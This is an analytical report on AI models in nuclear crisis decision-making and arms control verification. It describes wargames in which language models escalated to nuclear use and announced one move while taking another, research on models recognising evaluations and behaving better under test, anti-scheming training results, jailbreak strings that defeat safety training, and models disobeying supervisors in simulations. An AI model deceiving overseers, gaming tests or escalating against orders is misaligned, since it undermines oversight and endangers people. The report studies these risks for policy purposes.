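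In Payne's game two nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals, face each other in one of seven kinds of crisis. Each turn works like this:

1. Each model writes an assessment of the situation, its opponent and its own abilities.
2. It predicts the opponent's next move.
3. It announces what it intends to do, then separately chooses what it will really do. The 30 options run from surrender to full nuclear war, and the model sees them described in words without numbers.
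4. Both moves take effect at the same time. Occasionally the program replaces a move with a more violent one, and only the side that made the move knows it was an accident.

Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each model therefore played 14 sides, including both sides of the game against itself. The table gives Payne's percentages as numbers of sides.

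| Level reached, out of 14 sides | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike or higher | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Full strategic nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Press accounts differ on what the study's figure of 95 per cent measures. In the paper, it is the share of games (20 of 21) in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts or threatening displays, not the share in which anyone used a nuclear weapon. Even the first row of the table may slightly overstate use, because it apparently also counts a side that went straight to threatening a strategic strike.

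Payne gives conflicting accounts of the two full nuclear wars under GPT-5.2. The main text explains that the model chose a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and that the accident rule turned both into all-out war. Some footnotes say instead that the model chose all-out war. Gemini itself chose all-out war on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike.

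Deadlines seem to have made a large difference. In games without a stated deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold on one of the six sides it played and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold on all eight sides it played and won six games. In one of them, it held back for 18 turns, then launched a nuclear campaign on the nineteenth, just before time ran out. Payne concludes that a model that appears safe in one time frame can be dangerous in another, so testers should vary the time available as well as the scenario. He acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the story, because only some of the scenarios had a deadline.

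No model in the tournament chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest option they chose was a return to the starting position, which they picked 45 times, or about 7 per cent of the time. Payne could observe what happened after 268 nuclear moves, and the opponent backed down in only a quarter of those cases.

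Claude's announcements did not reliably predict its actions. At low levels of conflict it did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. In the middle of the range it went further than announced in 70 per cent of cases, and its opponents did not adjust. This matters because confidence-building measures depend on announcements that a rival can learn to rely on. But Payne's rules invited deception by asking for a public signal and a private action on every turn, and staff using a model to draft honest notifications would not be inviting it to deceive.

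Some of Payne's wider conclusions have little evidence behind them. He argues that conflict can speed up when both sides find each other credible, and cites the game between two copies of Claude, which crossed the nuclear threshold on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, and their game lasted 40 turns. The assigned roles may explain some of the models' other behavior. The instructions described one leader as unpredictable, so Gemini's statement that its unpredictability was an asset partly reflected its assigned role. Every game produced a winner, including those that reached full nuclear war.

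The largest gap is between these games and real staff work. In all three experiments, the models made the decisions. In the deployments that governments and companies have described, models search, summarise and draft for people who can phone a colleague, consult a lawyer, wait for another satellite pass or refuse to sign, and whose families are within range of the enemy's missiles. But a staff can also pass on a model's mistake without anyone deciding to trust it, as apparently happened with the Chinese ship, and a game between two models cannot reproduce that. A closer test would give serving officers a mix of accurate and false AI-written reports under time pressure and record which ones they check.

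## Whether the wording of existing agreements reaches machine learning

No arms control treaty in force in December 2026 mentions machine learning. Any duty these treaties impose on their member states concerning military language models must therefore come from wording written for other purposes.

### Which agreements remain

The end of New START left American and Russian nuclear forces without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* notes that the United States had never answered Putin's offer to keep to the limits for another year. Most of the remaining agreements between the two countries are older ones on accidents, incidents and notifications. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*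 listed the hotline agreement as still in force in January 2020, and neither government appears to have ended any of these older agreements since.

| Agreement | Who is bound | Status in December 2026 | What the wording covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | United States, Russia | In force | A link between leaders |
| Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | United States, Russia | In force | Unexplained events and some launches |
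| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | United States, Russia | In force | Behaviour of ships and aircraft |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987, and launch notifications, 1988 | United States, Russia | In force | Messages about missile launches |
| Dangerous Military Activities Agreement, June 1989 | United States, Russia | In force | Conduct of forces near each other |
| Strategic exercises agreement, September 1989 | United States, Russia | In force | Notice of one large bomber exercise a year |
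| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions | Most states, including the United States, Russia and China | In force | Materials and purposes |
| Additional Protocol I, 1977 | More than 170 states, including Russia and China but not the United States | In force | Weapons, means and methods of warfare |
| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | Canada and many European states | In force without the United States or Russia | Observation flights |
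| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty, 1990 | Formerly NATO and Warsaw Pact members | Russia has left; NATO members have suspended it | Tanks, artillery, aircraft |
| ABM, INF, START I and New START treaties | Formerly the United States and Russia | Ended in 2002, 2019, 2009 and 2026 | Missiles, launchers, radars, bombers, warheads |

Either government could leave the remaining agreements fairly quickly. The June 1989 agreement requires six months' written notice, and the September one requires twelve (U.S. Department of Defense, 1989).

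China never joined the American-Soviet agreements, so they do not bind it. Alberque and colleagues list separate agreements that China has made with Russia and with the United States. Russia and China have notified each other of some missile launches since a 2009 agreement. The United States and China signed two memoranda in 2014, on announcing major military activities and on encounters between their ships and aircraft, but neither is legally binding.

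In November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin issued a declaration in Shenzhen promising a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Words about objects

New START's central limits applied to missiles, bombers, launchers and warheads. The treaty (U.S. Department of State, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, 2010) allowed "modernization and replacement" of these weapons and let each side decide the structure of its forces. If Russia had installed a model to recommend targets for its missiles, the totals would not have changed and Russia would have had nothing to declare.

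The treaty on conventional forces in Europe defined a battle tank by its weight (at least 16.5 tonnes) and its gun. The definition did not mention a crew, so a tank controlled by a program would still have counted towards the ceiling, but the treaty would not have limited the program itself.

A single word can decide whether an agreement applies to a new machine. The Incidents at Sea Agreement leaves out drones because it defines aircraft as "manned" craft, while the 1989 agreement on dangerous activities includes them because it covers "any military aircraft". The INF Treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that flies mostly by aerodynamic lift, and Russia later argued that this made armed American drones illegal. The United States rejected the argument, but the dispute shows that a definition can also cover machines its drafters probably never considered.

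### An AI agent disrupts a command network

Agreements about events or conduct are more promising, because they may apply whatever the cause. In a hypothetical case, an American destroyer is watching a Russian exercise in the Barents Sea, and an AI agent manages the ship's radio frequencies. While trying to clear a noisy channel, and without an order from any officer, the agent transmits so strongly that a Russian frigate loses contact with its helicopter.

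The 1989 agreement, in the United Nations text, seems to apply:

- **Interference.** The lost contact fits the definition, because the agent's signal did "interrupt" a link for controlling forces.
- **Personnel and equipment.** The duty concerns the activities of both. Personnel means "any individual", so the agent is not personnel, but equipment includes "any ship", and the ship's transmitter caused the trouble.
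- **Intention.** The clause on interference doesn't mention it. The officials who told the Los Angeles Times that the pact covered only unintentional acts would have had no reason to exclude this one.
- **Harm.** The interference must be of a kind that "could cause harm to personnel or damage to equipment". A helicopter out of contact over a cold sea probably qualifies.
- **Place and time.** The forces are "in proximity" and it is peacetime.

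The frigate's crew may therefore report the problem, and the destroyer's crew must quickly stop it once they "establish" that their own activities are the cause. This assumes that they can find out whether they are the cause. If the agent keeps no usable record of what it transmitted, they could honestly reply that they have found nothing.

Small changes to the case take it outside the agreement. If the agent runs in a company's data centre in Virginia and reaches the Russian network over the internet, the company's server is not "materiel of the armed forces". The agreement does not define proximity, but few lawyers would apply the term across an ocean. If the agent runs on a satellite, the definition of aircraft excludes spacecraft. If the disrupted network belongs to an ally, the clause does not apply, because it covers only the forces of the two parties.

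Suppose the agent leaves the radio link intact but alters one position report. The definition refers to the "operation" of "information transmission means and systems". One lawyer could argue that a system delivering false reports is not operating properly, and another that nobody limited the transmission. The International Court of Justice held in 2009 that a general term in a long-lasting treaty can take on a newer meaning, so the phrase could well cover networks that did not exist in 1989. But the agreement gives no court the power to decide whether it covers the altered report. The two sides would have to discuss that in their Joint Military Commission, and it is not publicly known whether that body still meets.

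The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 does not cover interference with a helicopter's radio. Under Article 3, each side must immediately report "signs of interference" with its missile warning systems or with "related communications facilities", if this could create a risk of nuclear war. If the agent had instead cut the link to a Russian early-warning radar, Russia would have had to tell the United States, whatever the cause, and the United States might then have learned that its own agent had done something wrong.

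A commentary from Russia Matters suggests the 1989 clause as a starting point for preventing dangerous incidents in cyberspace. That seems reasonable, but a new version would need to drop the proximity condition, cover altered information as well as blocked signals, and specify who is responsible for a company's server.

### A false warning leads to an alert

In another invented case, a model at a Russian headquarters combines intercepted messages, news reports and satellite pictures, and wrongly concludes that the United States is preparing a nuclear attack. The officers believe it. Commanders raise the alert level of the missile forces, and American satellites photograph mobile launchers leaving their garages. The 1989 agreement does not apply, because nobody has interfered with the other side's network. The 1971 agreement has four articles that might:

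- Article 1 concerns safeguards against "accidental or unauthorized use" of nuclear weapons. Its phrase "organizational and technical arrangements" is wide enough to include software. But commanders with full authority ordered this alert. Even if a president launched missiles because of a false report, the launch would be authorised.
- Article 2 concerns a possible nuclear detonation, and there has been none.
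- Article 3 requires a report if "missile warning systems" detect "unidentified objects". The model is not a missile warning system, and there was no object. A model inside the warning system that invented five missiles would raise the same doubt as the American false alarm of November 1979.
- Article 5 deals with other "unexplained nuclear incidents". Each side must act so as to reduce the chance that the other will misinterpret its actions, and may give or request information.

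Article 5 fits best, if an alert without an obvious reason counts as a nuclear incident. Even then, Russia is free not to notify the United States. Neither agreement would require a government that did send a notice to mention that a model was involved.

New START, which has since lapsed, had a more suitable clause. If a party determined that its own actions "may lead to ambiguous situations", Article VIII required it to take measures to increase openness and predictability, whatever the cause of the ambiguity. These could include advance information about the "increased readiness" of its strategic forces. But the clause relied on each government's judgement of its own behaviour, and commanders who expect an attack may not want to explain their actions to the suspected attacker.

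### Lasers and "other physical principles"

The ABM Treaty was meant to cover defences that nobody had built yet. Article II, in the text from the Federation of American Scientists, defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V bans developing, testing or deploying space-based or mobile systems or their components.

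Under Agreed Statement D, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), the two sides will discuss specific limits on future systems that are "based on other physical principles" and include components "capable of substituting for" interceptors, launchers or radars.

In 1983 President Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defence that included lasers in space. Whether the United States could test such a laser depended on how these provisions fitted together:

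- On the narrow reading, "currently" means that the list in Article II only describes the technology of 1972. Article V therefore bans tests of any space-based defence, including lasers. Statement D adds that the two sides may develop and test new kinds of fixed, land-based defences but may not deploy them without further agreement.
- On the broad reading, Article II lists everything that counts as a component, so Article V does not cover lasers. Only Statement D does, and it restricts deployment but not testing.

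Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, announced the broad reading of the ABM Treaty on television on 6 October 1985. The next day Paul Nitze, the President's special adviser on arms control, sent him a memorandum, *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, in which he called the legal question ambiguous. Nitze wrote that American negotiators had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems and that the Soviet side had resisted them.

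Nitze also saw a practical risk. If the United States read single sentences literally in order to test lasers, the Soviet Union could do the same to defend its radar near Krasnoyarsk. Agreed Statement F exempted space-tracking radars without qualification, and the American complaint about the radar depended on reading that exemption in light of the whole treaty. The planned five-year, $26 billion research programme complied with the traditional reading anyway.

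Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation in 1972, complained that the new interpretation would gut the treaty. Later that month Shultz promised that the United States would keep to the narrow reading in practice (Los Angeles Times, *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*). The argument continued for years. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, found the broad reading "fully justified by the treaty text and its negotiating history" (Los Angeles Times, *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*). Senator Sam Nunn replied that the Senate had clearly understood that it was approving a ban on such development (Los Angeles Times, *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*).

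John Rhinelander, a lawyer who had helped negotiate the treaty, thought the real issue was "what is a component", according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation*. According to another State Department document, Pentagon officials argued that an interceptor fired from space could fall under "other physical principles" because it found its target by ultraviolet and infrared light instead of radar. By this argument, changing an ordinary interceptor's guidance system could exempt it from the ban on testing in space. A government could try the same argument with new guidance software.

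Nitze and the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov discussed getting around the problem by setting thresholds of measured capability. The treaty already had one for radars, set at three million for power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square metres. Thresholds suit lasers because engineers can measure their power, but there is no comparable measure of how a machine learning model will affect a commander's decisions.

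One drafting lesson is to state which activities are banned for the future technology itself. In a 1997 statement on defences against shorter-range missiles, Clinton and Yeltsin agreed not to "develop, test, or deploy" space-based interceptors or components based on other physical principles that could replace them (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1997).

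Statement D's test of substitution is a separate weakness. A program that helps a radar distinguish warheads from decoys improves the radar without replacing it, so Statement D would not have covered it. Drafters who want to cover machine learning would have to include improvements as well as replacements.

### The right to ask, and bans on a purpose

The START drafters left future technology undefined. The Second Agreed Statement to START I, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements*, let either side raise the question of a "new kind of strategic offensive arm" in the treaty's commission. These statements are legally binding, according to an official analysis that FAS reproduces. Article V of New START gave the same right to a party that believed such an arm was "emerging". The other party did not have to stop its work or accept a limit.

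Russia accepted that New START covered one of its newer weapons, the Avangard glide vehicle, because it rode on a missile that the treaty already covered, and showed the vehicle to American inspectors in 2019. Russia did not accept that the treaty covered its nuclear-powered torpedo, and this clause gave the United States no means of limiting the torpedo.

A right to ask about new arms is useful when technology is changing, because nobody has to predict what will be invented. But software that advises a commander is hard to describe as an "arm", and the other side has to notice it before asking. The START I drafters stated that the novelty of one kind of new missile front section "would be verifiable by national technical means", but those means could not verify that a machine learning model in a headquarters was new.

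The bans on chemical and biological weapons cover new technology better because they forbid a purpose. The biological convention covers germs and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so a germ weapon is illegal even if a model helped to design it. Choosing a purpose to forbid is difficult for command software, because running an army is lawful and a staff may use one model both to draft memos and to rank targets. States could forbid something narrower, such as using software to order a nuclear launch, and that ban would apply to any future kind of program. Inspectors would still struggle to establish what a particular program was for.

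### Legal reviews under Article 36

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, is the only treaty in the table that requires states to examine new military technology before they use it. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own rules require legal reviews of weapons.

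Reviewers usually first ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright. They then ask whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering and whether its users can direct it at a military target. For a bomb, they can rely on tests of its accuracy and blast.

The protocol does not define "weapon", "means" or "method", so it is unclear how much decision-support software Article 36 covers. Suppose a headquarters buys three programs. The first drafts supply reports, and hardly anyone would call it a means of warfare. The second sends commands to an armed drone, and a reviewer would have to treat it as part of the weapon. The third ranks buildings as possible targets for an officer to approve, and the protocol's wording leaves its status unclear.

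A government could leave the ranking program out of its reviews because it destroys nothing and a person makes the decision. But if the officer approves nearly every suggestion within seconds, the program largely determines what the army attacks, which is a good reason to review it as a means of warfare, or to review the whole procedure as a new method. Reviews need not be limited to physical weapons, since the US Air Force extended its own to cyber capabilities in 2011. A model that only summarises intelligence is further from the attack, and many governments would probably not review it, although its mistakes could matter more in a nuclear crisis.

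Updates also complicate reviews. A bomb stays much the same in storage after it passes its review, but an operator can fine-tune a model, change its instructions or connect it to a new tool in an afternoon. If a supplier releases a new version every month and a full review takes four months, staff must use either a version at least four months old or one that nobody has reviewed. Reviewers could instead approve a range of changes in advance and repeat a fixed set of tests after each update. This would be quicker but would miss any change in behaviour that the tests did not cover.

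A review also covers only legality, which leaves out other dangers. A model can give commanders a false warning without breaking any rule on weapons, and the alert that follows may also be lawful.

Even a thorough review does little to reassure a rival, because each government reviews its own systems and Article 36 does not require it to publish or share the results. Only about twenty states are publicly known to carry out such reviews regularly, and they keep most of the findings secret, partly because test results could reveal a system's weaknesses. Some governments have described their procedures during international talks on autonomous weapons. A foreign officer can learn from these descriptions who reviews a model and at what stage, but not whether a particular model was reviewed or how it performed.

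## Where verification methods fail on a model inside a command system

No treaty in force mentions machine learning, so suppose that Arland and Brenia, the invented states from the discussion of the transparency-security trade-off, write one that does. Both have nuclear missiles and warning radars. Their treaty's only rule bans language models anywhere in the chain from warning sensor to launch recommendation. Applied to the United States, the rule would cover every step from the first radar or satellite detection to the options that advisers put to the President. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) supports a wider binding ban on AI systems in "nuclear deployment pipelines".

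A rule about language models would not cover the signal filters that have triggered missile warnings since the early Cold War, but a rule about AI might. One American legal definition of AI would include those filters. Andrew Fishberg points out, in his chapter of Horschig's *On The Horizon* (2025), a collection from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that the definition is broad enough to include a spreadsheet fitting a straight line to data. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist in nuclear arms control, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that "no AI in NC3" is "profoundly wrong", because AI will greatly help early warning. Even with the narrower rule, lawyers would still argue about whether it covers a model that reads radar images and writes text.

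Brenia breaks the rule in a small way. Staff in its underground warning centre combine reports from radars and satellites. One server there runs a language model that condenses the reports into half a page for the duty general but controls nothing. Arland wants to find out whether the model exists.

### Seven methods and one server

Arland starts with its satellites, which can photograph the radars, the bunker and any new construction. The pictures show that Brenia has a warning system and roughly which directions it covers. But they wouldn't reveal the model's server, which uses about as much electricity as a kettle and arrived in a crate that could have held a photocopier. Brenia couldn't prove its innocence by opening a door during a satellite pass, as Morić and Korda want missile crews to do, because the picture would show a room full of computers. A spy or defector might tell Arland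 about the model, as Pasechnik told Britain about Soviet germ weapons, but Arland might then be unable to make the accusation without exposing its source.

In a data exchange, Arland would ask for a list of every program in the chain, with its supplier, its version and the networks connected to it. The list would be long, since Shanahan counts more than 100 separate NC3 systems in the US Air Force alone, and many conventional systems feed into them. A declaration would commit Brenia to a statement that later evidence could contradict. But Brenia could leave out one program and the rest of the list would still be consistent, whereas a hidden missile leaves gaps in the records of a factory, a depot and a base. The declaration could also be false without anyone lying, because an analyst in another ministry may have used a chatbot to write a report that the bunker receives as ordinary intelligence.

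A counting rule would use something visible as a stand-in for the hidden model. Arland might propose that every server with chips suited to running large models counts as a language model, whatever Brenia uses it for. SALT II treated the 180 Soviet launchers at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk similarly. That rule was safe for the United States because it could overcount but not undercount. A server rule could do both. It would count machines that Brenia needs for processing radar signals, so Brenia would lose them, and it could miss a small model on an ordinary computer or a model in another city that received Brenia's reports.

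START I gave each mobile missile a serial number. The closest equivalent for software is a hash, a short code that a standard procedure calculates from an entire file. If one of a model's 70 billion weights changes, the hash changes completely. Inspectors could record the hash of each declared program, recalculate it on their next visit and confirm that the file was the same. But a hash does not reveal what kind of program a file contains, and it can't be used to count copies because every copy of a file has the same hash.

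Tags would be more useful if the treaty required Brenia to declare every file allowed in the chain and treated any other file as a violation, as START I treated an unlisted missile. Inspectors would not have to recognise a language model, but they would have to examine every machine, and Brenia would have to revise the list after every security patch. Arland would also learn from the list which versions of which programs the warning centre runs, and therefore which known faults to attack.

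On-site inspectors could copy the disks, trace the cables and question the duty officers. Finding the model would prove a violation, but finding nothing would show only that the machines they examined didn't contain it at the time. Under the INF Treaty, the host had an hour to stop movement at a base after inspectors named it. Brenia could send a 140-gigabyte model to another building in about two minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. If it stored the weights encrypted, it could make them unreadable just by deleting the key.

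The inspectors could use size to decide what to open, as under START, and examine only files larger than a gigabyte. But Brenia could split the model into smaller files, and the inspectors would still have to examine many large files from its archive of satellite pictures. They could learn more from full copies of the disks, but those would also show Arland exactly how strong a radar signal has to be before Brenia's system raises an alarm.

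Arland could also ask for logs of the messages that passed through the warning centre and the results of Brenia's own software tests, which would be the equivalent of missile telemetry. Keeping months of false logs consistent would take Brenia some effort. But missiles sent their telemetry by radio, so a listening state could compare its own recording with the one the testing state handed over. Arland has no recording of its own from inside the bunker, so it would have to rely on a file written by Brenia's computers. An unedited file would also be full of secret intelligence.

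Notification is the easiest method for Brenia to accept, but also the weakest. Brenia might promise to announce any change to the software in the warning centre. Notices of missile launches are informative partly because radars and satellites also detect the launch, so an unannounced one would be noticed. Nobody outside the centre can observe a software update, so Arland would never learn that a notice was missing.

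### What is different about software

Several of these failures occur because a model has no outward physical signature. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that older methods relied on physical measurements, which trained experts could check independently against an objective standard. They give the neutron test for the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles as an example and find no equivalent for AI. The difficulty is older than AI, since the 1994 detargeting pledge also concerned computer contents that no outsider could read.

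Software also has no minimum dangerous quantity, which Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist, discusses in a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The IAEA can use physics to estimate in advance how much plutonium matters, but the danger of an AI system depends on its data, training and design as well as its computing power. In Arland's case, a single model is enough to matter if it can write half a page well enough.

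Watching a weapon being destroyed used to give inspectors their most convincing evidence, but watching a model being deleted proves less because the model can be copied. When a Soviet crew burned an SS-20's motors, the Soviet Union had one missile fewer. If Brenia's technicians delete the model in front of inspectors, another copy may exist elsewhere. The IAEA can plan its visits around the days or weeks that a state needs to turn plutonium into bomb parts, but even after an honest deletion, Brenia could reinstall the model in minutes. Fujimoto and Benz compare the problem with the Biological Weapons Convention, where dual-use research, widely available skills and the number of private companies have all obstructed verification. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify.

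Brenia could also break the rule without changing the weights. Suppose it declares a second model, which uses the radars' maintenance records to show engineers which parts are wearing out. The rule allows this because the model handles no warnings. After the inspectors leave, an administrator gives the program permission to read incoming warning messages and adds an instruction to summarize them. The hash of the weights still matches. Staff might do this without planning to cheat, because they are busy and the tool is already there.

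The Federation of American Scientists report, based on a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists, uses the term "function creep" for this gradual movement towards more sensitive work. It recommends that agencies require a new review, new tests and new permission before a tool is used for a riskier job. A government could enforce this on its own staff fairly well because it can check their computers whenever it likes, but a rival would see only the written policy.

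The maintenance tool also shows how hard it is to separate permitted uses from banned ones, because a bank could use the same file to draft letters. Military users are open about the general trend toward using AI. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". The statement mentions analyzing large amounts of data but does not show that language models handle missile warnings.

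Arland and Brenia would therefore have to decide where the chain begins. If they start it at the bunker wall, inspectors have a definite place to check, but an analyst outside can still read a model's summary and phone the duty general. If they include everything that influences the recommendation, the rule covers much of Brenia's intelligence service. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Most of this work would probably be outside the wall.

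Private suppliers add a legal difficulty. Arland and Brenia are parties to the treaty, but a company may have built the model, and its engineers may send updates that the defence ministry barely examines. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* lists three such partnerships in the United States: Anduril with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin with Meta. A company would probably resist giving foreign inspectors access to its weights, which may be its most valuable property.

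The Chemical Weapons Convention partly addresses this problem by requiring each member to pass laws that bind companies on its territory. Arland and Brenia could do the same, so this difficulty is probably the easiest of these to reduce. National laws would not help if the supplier were in a third country. They would also help little if Brenia had downloaded an open model, as the Chinese researchers who made ChatBIT did with Llama, because there would be no supplier to question.

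### The officer in the diagram

If a complete ban is unworkable, the two states could allow the model provided a person remains in control. They would first have to agree on what human control means. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) finds no shared understanding of "human control" or "human-in-the-loop". The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that countries may have no way to verify human control over each other's nuclear weapons.

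A diagram of Brenia's warning centre might show a box marked "duty general" between the model's summary and the launch recommendation. It would not show whether the general has ten minutes or forty seconds, whether he reads the radar reports himself or only the summary, whether his training included cases in which the model was wrong, or what happened to the last officer who ignored the model.

Time pressure alone can change what human approval means. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, cites press claims that Israeli officers under pressure to work faster sometimes acted as a "rubber stamp" for targets from a program called Lavender. He also cites a report that an operator using Project Maven could approve 80 targets in an hour, compared with 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. Ford, who once ran the State Department's arms control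 work, adds that he can't assess either claim from outside and that both systems may work extremely well.

Arland's inspectors would have the same trouble. They could ask for duty rosters and training records, watch an exercise and count how often the general overruled the model. If he never did, he might have been approving everything without checking, or the model might have been right every time. They could learn more by planting errors in the summaries and seeing how many he caught. But he would know that foreigners were watching and would probably read more carefully than usual.

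Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting wanted testers to evaluate people and software together in realistic conditions, not only the model. This is good advice for Brenia's own testers, who can plant errors on an ordinary night shift without telling anyone, but foreign inspectors are unlikely to get that chance. Panda also wants the American vetting programme for nuclear personnel to expand as AI spreads into nuclear command. Vetting can show that an officer is reliable, but even a reliable officer may not have time to check a summary.

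### Why testing the model does not settle it

Another fallback would be to allow any model that passes a joint test, but the amount of testing looks daunting. Fishberg cites an estimate that proving a self-driving car 1,000 times safer than a human driver would take a billion hours of driving, or more than 110,000 years, and that any change to the car would mean starting over.

Language models are easier to test in this respect. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a dangerous error occurs in fewer than one case in a million, testers need about three million trials without an error. If each trial is a simulated crisis lasting ten minutes, the trials would take 57 years one after another, but a thousand copies of the model could finish them in three weeks. Making the simulations resemble a real crisis is much harder. Shanahan writes that no current simulation can capture the complexity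 of the whole nuclear command enterprise during a crisis. As with Article 36 reviews, any update or change of instructions would also call for new tests.

A deeper problem is that a model may respond differently when a prompt looks like a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people.

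In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, trained models to reason about a written rule against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information or breaking an instruction. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and further experiments indicated that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

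Suppose Brenia's model gives a dangerously wrong summary in 2 per cent of real crises. Suppose also that it responds differently to 90 per cent of tests because they look like tests, and makes no dangerous errors in those. In 1,000 trials, inspectors would expect to see 2 dangerous summaries instead of 20, so they would underestimate the risk tenfold. Running more trials would make their estimate more precise, but it would still be about ten times too low.

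A model can behave this way without intending to, because developers reward good answers in situations that look like tests, and the training may produce a model that gives good answers mainly there. An owner could also build such a model deliberately. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. Arland cannot test the model in its real conditions, because those would be a nuclear crisis.

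Help Net Security compares the problem to malware that stays inactive when it detects a test environment. Security engineers respond by making the environment look more like an ordinary computer, and AI testers can similarly use realistic prompts. But engineers can also search malware's code for the condition that activates it, which testers can't do with a model because its weights contain no readable code.

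Interpretability researchers try to find such conditions by examining what happens inside a model. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced the internal steps behind individual answers from one of its models, and reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Later that year, the company found internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test. When researchers suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved more often. This suggests that a developer can sometimes check how much a model's good test results depend on its recognising the test.

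A treaty needs stronger evidence. Fujimoto and Benz judge that interpretability methods cannot yet provide evidence that AI experts in general would accept as conclusive. Unlike the neutron test, these methods have no agreed reference readings. A method that explains only one answer in four is also too incomplete to settle an accusation between nuclear powers.

Fujimoto and Benz go further, arguing that if states deployed today's models in military applications, nobody could realistically enforce an arms control agreement. They cite experiments in which models escalated simulated conflicts, and some disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes. This conclusion is too broad, because Arland could still count Brenia's missiles and silos whether or not a model wrote the warning summaries. But it could not verify a promise about how the model, or a staff that relies on it, would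 behave in a crisis.

### What the inspected side would give away

Suppose Brenia is unusually open and gives Arland the model's training examples and a list of its known failures. The examples include intercepted messages, so Arland would learn which of its own radio links Brenia can read. One listed failure is that the model gives too much weight to the later of two conflicting radar reports. Knowing this would help Arland judge the model, but Arland could also use it to time a false signal so that the duty general reads that nothing is happening. A third country that stole the list could use the same weakness to make him think that an attack had begun.

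Even naming the model could be risky. In 2023 Zou and colleagues found strings of text that made small open models ignore their safety training, and the same strings often worked on commercial chatbots whose weights the researchers had never seen. If Brenia declares that it fine-tuned a particular open model, Arland can download the original and practise attacks on it. A seemingly harmless entry in a data exchange may therefore be nearly as useful to an attacker as access to the server.

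Daley calls his requirement for this problem filterability. Inspectors should be able to get the answer about compliance separately from other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected and kept. He also warns that a rival can store inspection data and analyse it years later with better tools, so the inspected state has to guard against methods that do not exist yet. He considers it unproven that monitoring could meet the requirement even for the large computing centres that train models, where inspectors can at least start with visible buildings and power supplies.

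The warning centre is a harder case because, to find out whether it contains a language model, inspectors have to examine programs and messages that also show how the centre works. If Brenia restricts what they can see, Arland remains unsure and asks for more access, which gives Brenia more to fear. Daley expects better analysis to make this worse in some cases, because a tool that can detect more violations can also extract more secrets from the same data.

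### How far hardware checks can go

Inspectors may do better to check the connections around the model than the model itself. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, proposes that AI programs assisting with early warning stay physically disconnected from nuclear launch authority. Where information has to pass between two networks, engineers can use a one-way link, often called a data diode. In a common design, an optical fibre has a light source only at the sending end and a light detector at the other, so no software change can make the receiving end send anything back.

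An inspector could check such a link much as older inspectors checked equipment:

1. Both sides examine the design and agree on the parts.
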